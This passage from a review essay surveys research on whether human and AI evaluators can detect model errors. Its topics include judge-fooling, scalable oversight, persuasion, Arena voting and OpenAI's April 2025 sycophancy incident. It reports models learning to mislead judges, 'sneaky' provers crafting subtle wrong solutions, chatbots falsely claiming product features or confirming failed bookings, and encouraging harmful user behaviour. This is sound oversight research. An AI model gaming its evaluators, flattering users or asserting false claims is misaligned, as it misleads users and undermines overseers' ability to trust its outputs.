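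A model can learn to mislead its judge even after improving honestly for a while. Some of the tactics this model learned would not work on people, such as impersonating the judge or a critic, which about 90% of its solutions did by 30% of the way through training. But it also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared problems flawed, any of which might sway a hurried human evaluator.

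Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested whether errors that fool one AI judge also fool others. Training models on their own verdicts about school mathematics raised the judge's pass rate from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. By the end, the judge was therefore accepting at least 92% of the wrong answers. The errors also fooled models from other developers. Even when an answer passed only if three of these models agreed, 55% of the errors were accepted. Zhou had restricted the model's reasoning, so, as in the reading experiment, it had little chance of being right.

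Judges that reason before deciding do not reliably solve the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with such judges learned to score well with a stronger reference judge by writing outputs that mislead AI judges. These outputs also did well on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark that relies on an AI judge.

None of these experiments had human evaluators. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did include people, and its design separates what the model knows from what the judge can check, which the reading experiment did not. The chatbot advised shoppers and could see every product's features, while the shoppers saw few of them and had to ask the chatbot. During training, a larger language model played the shopper. It rated one version of the chatbot straight after the conversation, and another only after learning how the purchase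 would turn out.

Two hundred people then shopped with one version or the other. Right after the conversation, they rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once they learned whether the product met their needs, the rating of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell to 2.65, while the other's barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rates were 64% and 23%, respectively. The shoppers had no way to check what they were told, so this isn't evidence that they became worse at checking. It does show that their initial approval was a very poor measure of how well they had been served.

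In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the same group (Liang, Hu and colleagues) measured what the chatbot claimed before and after training on immediate approval. When its own information showed that a product lacked the desired feature, the chatbot said the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. When it had no information about the feature, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%, and admissions that it didn't know fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. Missing information can't explain the false claims in the first group of cases, where the chatbot had what it needed to be truthful but its judge couldn't tell whether its claims were true.

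Training with a lenient judge can also teach a model to stop admitting when it doesn't know the answer to a factual question. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), models could answer a short question or say "I don't know". One AI judge, at its default setting, accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong. Models trained on its verdicts learned to answer every question.

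### When unreliable feedback simply stops helping

Bad feedback may just fail to make a model better, rather than make it more misleading. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, had small language models supervise larger ones on mathematics, database queries and general instructions. The small models supplied the example answers that the larger ones first imitated, and later compared pairs of responses.

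Imitation worked fairly well, and the larger models became more accurate than the examples they had learned from. Training on comparisons then improved the models little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse. For this step, Ye and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO did improve the models when the comparisons were perfectly accurate, so the method itself was not the problem.

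DPO penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model. With a weak penalty, the model learned the mistakes in the comparisons, but a penalty strong enough to prevent this also kept the model from changing enough to correct the errors it had learned from the examples.

Ye and colleagues' alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to repair the examples. It splits the examples into two halves, and a model trained on each half writes new answers for the other. The evaluator compares each new answer with the old one, and the preferred answer stays. A fresh model then learns from the revised examples, and the process repeats. Each round replaces only a limited share of the examples, and training a fresh model each time keeps the model from drifting further towards whatever the evaluator likes. The method outperformed DPO in all four settings with AI supervisors.

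Ye and colleagues then tried both methods with people, who had one to two minutes to write an example answer and 30 to 60 seconds to compare two. Refinement kept improving the model over two rounds. Depending on the penalty, DPO either improved it slowly or improved it quickly and then levelled off. The results looked most like those from the simulations with bad examples and accurate comparisons, which suggests that people compared the answers fairly well despite the time limit. Because the tasks were everyday instructions and GPT-4o did the final scoring, the study doesn't show what happens when people can't tell which answer is better, or whether the trained models' mistakes became more convincing.

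Refinement also depends on the evaluator picking the better answer more than half the time. Wen and colleagues' readers judged single answers rather than comparing them, but they were wrong 58.5% of the time after the model was trained with the task-specific reward. Evaluators who were wrong that often when comparing answers would make the examples worse with each round.

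## Models trained to be correct or to persuade

A model rewarded for correctness instead of approval can earn the reward without explaining its answer clearly, and an experiment at OpenAI suggests that clarity can suffer. Such a reward therefore may not protect evaluators, although Wen and colleagues' results with their control models might suggest that it does.

### Right answers, unreadable solutions

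In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a large model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answers were correct.

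Seventy-five people judged solutions that the model wrote before training and at two later points. They had 45 seconds per solution, with no calculator or scratch paper. Half the solutions were wrong, so someone who accepted everything would have scored 50%. The evaluators became slower and less accurate as training went on, especially on problems that the model could not reliably solve. The paper shows their accuracy only in graphs, but OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

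This decline may be smaller than it appears, because the researchers asked people to judge whether the whole solution was valid but labelled a solution correct whenever its final answer was correct. Someone who followed the instructions and rejected a solution with garbled reasoning but the right final answer was therefore counted as wrong.

Studies with AI models as readers suggest that the problem is common but not universal. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, took problems that 12 reasoning models had all solved, showed two small models gradually longer portions of the written reasoning, and recorded how often the small models then reached the right answer. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help less (correlation −0.39). Harder tasks cannot explain this, since every model had solved the same problems. The most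 accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th out of 12 for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, came first.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, compared the same model before and after training. They had a stronger model work out the answer from the reasoning alone, then from the reasoning and the question together, and called the reasoning sufficient if the two answers agreed. When they rewarded a small model only for right answers, sufficiency fell on 17 of 40 tasks. It rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On many of the other tasks, the model could improve just as much without writing out any reasoning, so the reward did not encourage informative reasoning. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found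 that training only for correctness had a smaller effect in the same direction, lowering an AI judge's readability score by 2.1 points.

### Training solutions to be checkable

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy was to train the model to write solutions that a much weaker model could check. The method is a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier, which had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in training. Each round has two phases:

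1. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones. Its examples include solutions that provers wrote in earlier rounds.
2. The prover writes new solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns the most for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earns the most for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

The sneaky solutions then go into the verifier's next set of examples, so a trick that worked in one round tends to fail in the next.

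The prover's reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the prover's attempts at that problem. If V′ is positive, the prover receives V′ when the solution suits its role and −V′ when it does not. Otherwise it receives −1, whether the solution is right or wrong, so a solution must be convincing to get a positive reward. A variant that gave the role priority over V′ worked less well. The two roles seem to have developed distinct styles, which would let the verifier tell them apart without learning to recognise mistakes.

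The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly calculated Shawna's age as 9 but then gave 5 × 9 as 36. In round 3, it made Shawna 15, five times Aliya's age, and her father 75. The arithmetic in round 3 is correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

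People also judged the later sneaky solutions less accurately, but the evidence is weak. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness could have caused the decline.

In the main study with 75 people, the helpful prover's solutions became quicker and easier to judge over the rounds. By the end, people judged them about as accurately as those from the untrained model, even though the helpful prover solved far more problems. Training for checkability therefore roughly maintained evaluators' accuracy but did not improve it.

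The verifier had to be weaker than the prover, but not too weak. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced rambling solutions. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, although they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

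### The legibility tax

The helpful prover, which was trained to write checkable solutions, gained about half as much accuracy as the model trained only to give correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give the accuracy as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model.

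Kim and Lee used separate models for solving and explaining to try to avoid the legibility tax, which is the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to make its solutions easy to check. They train the solver only to find correct answers. The translator rewrites each solution in a form that a small verifier can check, and it loses reward if it changes the answer. A "sneaky" version of the translator, which is given the correct answer, writes convincing arguments for wrong ones so that the verifier learns to reject them.

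In Kim and Lee's test, the solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a prover trained roughly as Kirchner and colleagues trained theirs got 22.3%. The first two scores nearly match largely by design, since the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The gap between those scores and the prover's may exaggerate the tax because, as they acknowledge, the prover had no chance to reason before it wrote its solution.

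The solver gets 43% of problems wrong, and in the theoretical version of the game, the translator has to make those answers convincing too. Kim and Lee's training reward partly counters this because, among translations that score above average, a more convincing version of a wrong answer receives a lower reward. Nobody tested the translations on people, so it is unknown whether they help an evaluator catch the solver's mistakes.

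Separating the two jobs may not always be necessary. When Yu and colleagues added a reward for sufficient reasoning to the reward for right answers, the reasoning improved and the model remained as accurate as before. But their measure is lenient, because reasoning can count as sufficient even if it leaves out steps a person would need.

### Arguing for wrong answers

A persuasive model can convince an evaluator even when its answer is wrong. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people for an experiment using a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some people took the quiz alone, and others took it while chatting with a persuader, either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz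 takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for convincing them. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

| Persuader | Correct when it argued for the right answer | Correct when it argued for the wrong answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |

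People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude thus raised accuracy more than human persuaders did when it argued for right answers, and lowered it more when it argued for wrong ones. Quiz takers' sensitivity, by the formula for d′ given earlier, was about 1.1 with either kind of persuader. Compared with human persuaders, Claude mainly made people more willing to accept what it argued for, and hardly affected how well they told right answers from wrong ones. An evaluator facing a model that argued only for wrong answers would still have accepted 45% of them.

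A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, was less reassuring. People who took that quiz alone got 75.3% right, while those paired with DeepSeek averaged 70.7% across the two directions, so it lowered accuracy in the harmful direction more than it raised accuracy in the helpful one.

Quiz takers learned to be wary of Claude. Its advantage over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question. People's willingness to follow Claude fell significantly only on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. They also followed it less after it argued against a right answer and they stayed confident in that answer. People can learn this way only if they recognise at least some of the wrong answers, which they could do with quiz questions but might not be able to do with specialist work.

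### Political persuasion and false claims

Political opinions can't be scored as correct or incorrect, so a change of opinion does not show that someone has made a mistake, but researchers can check the factual claims a model uses to persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. They also assessed 466,769 claims using an AI fact-checker that they had tested against professional fact-checkers.

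Newer and larger models were not always more persuasive. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1), although both are thought to be much larger. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o shifted them by 8.6 points.

When the researchers gave models of different sizes the same conversational training, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate. Other changes affected persuasion and accuracy differently:

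| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the replies that a reward model predicted would persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Telling a model to use made-up information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

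The last row suggests that something other than false claims persuaded people. The number of checkable claims in a conversation best predicted persuasion, and models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong. When the researchers instructed the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

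A later study by some of the same researchers examined the separate question of whether people notice the false claims. Earlier comparisons of AI and human persuaders had produced mixed results, which *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes largely to differences in context. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

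Participants barely noticed inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Feeling that they had learned a lot was linked as closely to false claims as to true ones. Nobody had asked participants to check the claims, and they might have noticed more errors if they had been looking for them.

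The AI systems may have made too many claims for people to check. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, which leaves less than half a minute per claim. When the researchers limited an AI to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI systems in the 2026 experiments used fewer words of extreme certainty, such as "completely", than their human rivals did, although Liu and colleagues had linked Claude's advantage to such words.

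### Which goals keep evaluators accurate

People accept more of what a model tells them when it has been trained to persuade, so the effect on their accuracy depends on whether the model is right. Kirchner and colleagues tried a version of their game in which the prover earned its reward only by convincing the verifier, and they retrained the verifier each round on the solutions it had seen. People judged the solutions no more accurately from one round to the next, even though the verifier generally became harder to fool. This result comes from the same flawed pilot as the findings on sneaky solutions.

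Rewarding models for correctness alone made human evaluators less accurate. Evaluators stayed as accurate as before only when the reward also required solutions to convince a weak verifier trained on earlier deceptive solutions. This method needs a known answer to every training problem. Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained this way will also write clearly about problems whose answers nobody knows, but they did not test this, and they trained on only one set of school problems.

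## Ratings from users of released systems

Companies also use ratings from ordinary users to train models, choose which versions to release and compare them with competitors' models. These users click a thumbs-up or pick the response they prefer, for any reason, and nobody asks them to check whether a response is correct.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April and published a detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

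OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of users and used more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

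Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the model behaved:

- Its automated tests generally gave good results, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

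OpenAI released the update because the trial users had responded well. After two days of monitoring, it decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable, changed the model's standing instructions, and then restored the earlier version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment had likewise rated a chatbot well until they learned how their purchases had turned out.

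The episode shows that users' approval in a trial can be a poor guide to whether a model is fit for release. It is weaker evidence about users' accuracy, because OpenAI published no figures on how often the new version was wrong or how often users believed it, and someone can enjoy flattery without being misled about a fact. OpenAI also made several changes at once, so it is unclear how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

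### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that tested user feedback on its own. Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users played by another language model, which rated its replies. They then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations, using a method that needs only a good or bad label for each one.

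Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings:

- **Therapy-style conversations.** The chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent.
- **Bookings.** When its booking tool failed, which users could not see, the chatbot told them that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- **Advice.** When users were considering something harmful for the first time, the chatbot left out the likely consequences.
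- **Politics.** The chatbot strongly agreed with users' opinions, however extreme.

The false booking confirmations are the most relevant to evaluators' accuracy, because users approved a false statement. The users' skill made no difference, since they had no way to see the error.

In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change.

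Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead discouraged users from booking, which is harder to detect.

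All the users in the experiment were simulated, and Williams and colleagues had instructed them in ways that made them reward bad behaviour. The researchers argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would do the same. The experiment shows what training on exploitable ratings can lead to, but it doesn't measure how common such ratings are.

### How public voting works

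The largest public collection of user ratings comes from Chatbot Arena, a website later called LMArena and now Arena. A visitor writes a prompt and sees responses from two models. The visitor then votes for one, declares a tie or says both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. If two models have ratings R_A and R_B, the model predicts that A wins with probability

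1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A 100-point lead therefore means winning about 64% of the time, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

Voters may favour a response because it is long or neatly laid out. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced "style control" to estimate how much this matters. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the method, which adds style to the prediction:

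log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + … + γ₄z₄.

Here β is a model's strength after controlling for style. Each z is the difference between the two responses in one feature (length, headings, bold text or lists), and its γ is the weight voters give that feature. The length difference is divided by the combined length, so 20 extra tokens matter much more between two short answers than between two long ones.

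With style control, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Of the style features, length mattered most. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which later added tone and emoji to the analysis, reported a coefficient of 0.238 for length. The next largest in size was −0.043 for a negative tone, which counted against a response. Headings and a very positive tone each had a coefficient of about 0.029.

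*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models from a French government site that works in a similar way. When the ranking was adjusted for formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary, 36 models moved by at least ten places. The effect on a single vote was modest. A response with one standard deviation more bold text than the other had 11% higher odds of winning, equivalent to raising a 50% chance of winning to about 53%.

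The adjustment did not make the ranking a better guide to ability. Across 38 models, the unadjusted ranking correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The correlation fell to 0.70 after adjusting for formatting alone and to 0.64 after the full adjustment. Longer answers can be more complete, and better models may organise their answers better. Preferring well-presented answers is therefore not in itself a mistake, and style control can remove real information about quality along with bias.

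Citations are a more worrying case, because they are supposed to show that a claim has support. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. In a sample of roughly 800 conversations, an AI system checked whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Users favoured responses with more supporting citations (coefficient 0.285), but they favoured responses with more irrelevant citations almost as much (0.273). These are correlations, so something else about heavily cited responses may have attracted the votes. Still, users who checked the sources should have favoured supporting citations much more than irrelevant ones.

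### The dispute over Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's announcement included a score of 1417 on LMArena, but the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that differed from the downloadable model. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. According to The Decoder (2025), its responses in those contests were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

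In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They also changed their rules. The old rules had not specifically forbidden customised versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Once users had voted on the downloadable version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

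Meta had also tested many versions in private, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 on the site in the period before the launch. A developer that tests many versions and publishes the best score will benefit partly from luck. In its reply, Arena put this advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it disappears as new votes come in. But private testing also lets a developer find out what voters like, and a version that really is more pleasing will keep its lead as new votes come in.

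The dispute showed that a developer could gain votes by tailoring a model to voters' tastes. It did not show that voters had accepted more errors, because the published contests recorded people's preferences but not which responses were correct.

### Votes compared with checked facts

Small reviews of individual votes have produced different estimates of how reliable the votes are. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data and so has an interest in the result, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning response said that a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. In a sample of 100 contests, Miroyan and colleagues' three experts agreed with users 68% of the time, leaving out ties. Guessing would give 50% agreement. Some disagreement is expected, since only the person who wrote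 a prompt knows exactly what they wanted.

The largest comparison so far is *Factuality in the Arena*, which Arena published in July 2026. It covers about 130,000 ordinary contests and 40,000 with web search. Software extracted more than two million factual claims from the responses, and AI search agents estimated the probability that each was true. About 87% of the claims in ordinary contests were true. Responses averaged five claims each, so there were roughly two false claims for every three responses.

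Models that users preferred were only slightly more factual. Preference scores had risen for nearly all developers, but only OpenAI's models had become steadily more factual. The factual accuracy of Google's and Anthropic's models had barely changed over the previous year, so their rising preference scores were a poor sign of improving accuracy.

This does not show that users were missing more errors, because they may have noticed a false claim and still preferred the response for being more useful. The measure also tends to give cautious responses higher scores, since a response with one true claim scores higher than one with nineteen true claims and one false claim. Arena compared average scores for whole models, which cannot be used to tell how often users accepted a wrong answer.

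Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, looked at individual votes instead. They had an AI judge score the accuracy of both responses in 128,317 Arena contests from 0 to 10, then estimated how accuracy and style affected the vote. Their figures are for an average user who accepts at least one of the two responses, with everything else about the responses equal:

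| Difference between the two responses | How often the first one wins |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 against 3 | 73% |
| Accuracy of 10 against 7 | 57% |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% |

Users usually prefer a decent answer to a bad one, but an answer with a perfect score has only a small advantage over one that scores 7. Accuracy mattered even less on prompts where long, heavily formatted answers tend to win. If better models mostly produce answers near the top of the scale, votes will depend less on accuracy and more on style, even if users judge exactly as they did before.

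The scores are imperfect, however. A second AI judge often disagreed about answers in the middle of the scale, and an answer scored 7 may contain only a trivial flaw. Fradkin and colleagues also estimate that 16% of users give accuracy no weight, but that figure depends on their assumption that nobody prefers less accurate answers.

Votes can still rank models correctly even when many votes are based on style. Remeli and Hardt, in *Correct Looks Better*, had AI judges compare answers to benchmark questions. In 60% of pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, and the judges relied on superficial features to choose. Yet the resulting rankings closely matched the models' true accuracy. Human voters might not do as well, particularly on questions they ask because they don't know the answer.

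### Verdicts on models that did not change

Most of these studies do not show whether users' judgement has changed over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this with 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only models with fixed versions so they could compare votes on the same pair of models from month to month.

When users compared the same pair of models, the share of votes rating both responses as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose almost as fast after the researchers controlled for changes in the prompts, and it also rose among repeat users of the site. Users may have raised their standards as better models appeared, or they may have looked more closely and noticed more flaws.

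Users did not become worse at telling the models apart, at least in 2024, when they cast most of the votes. The stronger model kept winning about two-thirds of the votes that favoured one response, and this share would have moved towards half if users had become worse at telling a stronger model from a weaker one. The share had fallen in the first months after May 2023, but those months had few votes, on a small set of models.

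These results count against the idea that people become more lenient as they get used to better AI. But Chen and colleagues had no gold labels and identified the stronger model from the votes themselves, so voters could have consistently agreed on the wrong one. Because the site hid the models' names, the study also could not test whether people check less carefully when they trust a particular model.

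## Non-specialists checking specialist answers

Visitors to Arena ask whatever they like, and nobody checks whether their judgments are correct. Other researchers have given capable people questions from fields they don't know and scored their responses against established answers. These studies show more directly how well non-specialists can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### Specialist questions and a search engine

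GPQA (2023) is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them so that outsiders could not find the answers by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people with a PhD in the relevant field, or working towards one, got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they could use the whole web and spent more than 30 minutes on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out.

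After half an hour of searching, these non-specialists scored only nine percentage points above guessing. The questions are an extreme case, since they were meant to be hard to answer even with a search engine. GPQA also measured how well people answered questions themselves, not how well they checked a model's answers. An evaluator who sees a model's answer and reasoning has specific claims to look up, which might help, but a plausible wrong answer might also mislead someone who would otherwise have stayed unsure.

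### Questioning an unreliable assistant

People who could question a model did much better in an early experiment at Anthropic. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used a design called sandwiching, which Cotra had proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which the model does better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers then check those answers against the experts'.

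Participants could chat freely with an assistant that often made mistakes. One task was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions mostly from practice exams for school, university and professional students. The other was QuALITY with a five-minute limit, which was too short for participants to read the story, though the assistant had the full text.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
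| Model alone (best method) | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Estimated expert level | 90% | 94% |

The participants worked out when to trust the assistant. On MMLU, they mostly believed its facts but doubted its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option separately, as a true-or-false question in a fresh conversation, to see whether the assistant contradicted itself. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched the story for them.

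The figures for people come from only four participants per task, who answered 100 questions in each condition. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person in each group who had beaten the model unaided (with 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY), because the design requires people who lack something the model can provide. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which helped them learn what worked, but real evaluators rarely get this feedback. Participants were also overconfident, since on the MMLU questions where the group's combined confidence reached the maximum of 99%, its answer was right 81% of the time.

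### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and suggested a less impressive explanation for part of the gain. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. They were most accurate when they sent none. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

This is consistent with people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. It doesn't prove they did, because hard questions probably lead to longer conversations, and careful questioning might have helped on those questions too. On QuALITY, the length of the conversation made no difference. Deferring to the model can't explain much of the gain there, since nobody knew the story in advance. Finding and checking quotations is a more likely explanation.

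A person who defers to a model on questions they can't answer can do better than either would alone, without evaluating any of the model's arguments. Suppose the person knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions, and the model gets 75 of the 100 right. If the model's errors are spread evenly, it gets 75% of the other 50 questions right, so the pair scores 87.5%. If all 25 errors fall on questions the person doesn't know, the model gets only 25 of those 50 right, and the pair scores 75%, the same as the model alone.

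More generally, if the person knows a share k of the answers and the model's error rate on those questions is e, then

gain over the model alone = k × e.

The person adds value only on questions that they know and the model gets wrong. As the model improves, there are fewer of these:

| Model alone | Pair, if the errors are spread evenly | Pair, if the person knows none of the questions the model gets wrong |
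|---|---|---|
| 75% | 87.5% | 75% |
| 90% | 95% | 90% |
| 98% | 99% | 98% |

If errors are evenly spread, the person catches half of them at every level, and the gain shrinks only because the model makes fewer errors. But Recchia and colleagues expect future models to have more complete factual knowledge, so the errors may increasingly fall outside what the person knows. In that case the catch rate also falls, until the person accepts every wrong answer in the last column.

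Even these figures are generous, because they hold only if people are never wrong about what they know. Suppose instead that a person feels sure of half the answers and overrides the model on those, but is right about only 90% of them, while the model's errors are spread evenly. This person would raise the accuracy of a model that is right 75% of the time to 82.5%, but lower that of a model that is right 95% of the time to 92.5%.

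*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance on six hard questions about films, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. Deferral also has a more basic weakness as a way of checking. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* describes it as a paradox, because a person must already have the right answer to reliably avoid being misled.

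Older research on people working with AI fits the prediction that human help loses value as models improve. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 review of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Most of the AI systems tested were far weaker than today's, and the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

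### Twenty minutes of research per answer

Recchia and colleagues then tested people on questions they were unlikely to know the answers to. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people without web access answered four two-option questions each, first alone and then after chatting with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but the model's own answers were right 75% of the time.

In the main experiment, people had more time, better pay and access to the web. The 106 participants were UK-based freelancers, most with university degrees, who had already completed a short version of the task. They earned at least $840 for working through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language with a strictly logical grammar. Experts had written or adapted the questions so that nobody could find the answers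 by searching for the wording.

For each question, a participant went through these steps:

1. They read the question and its two possible answers, and moved a slider to show how likely each one seemed.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then moved the slider again.
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using any chatbot, and set the slider a final time.

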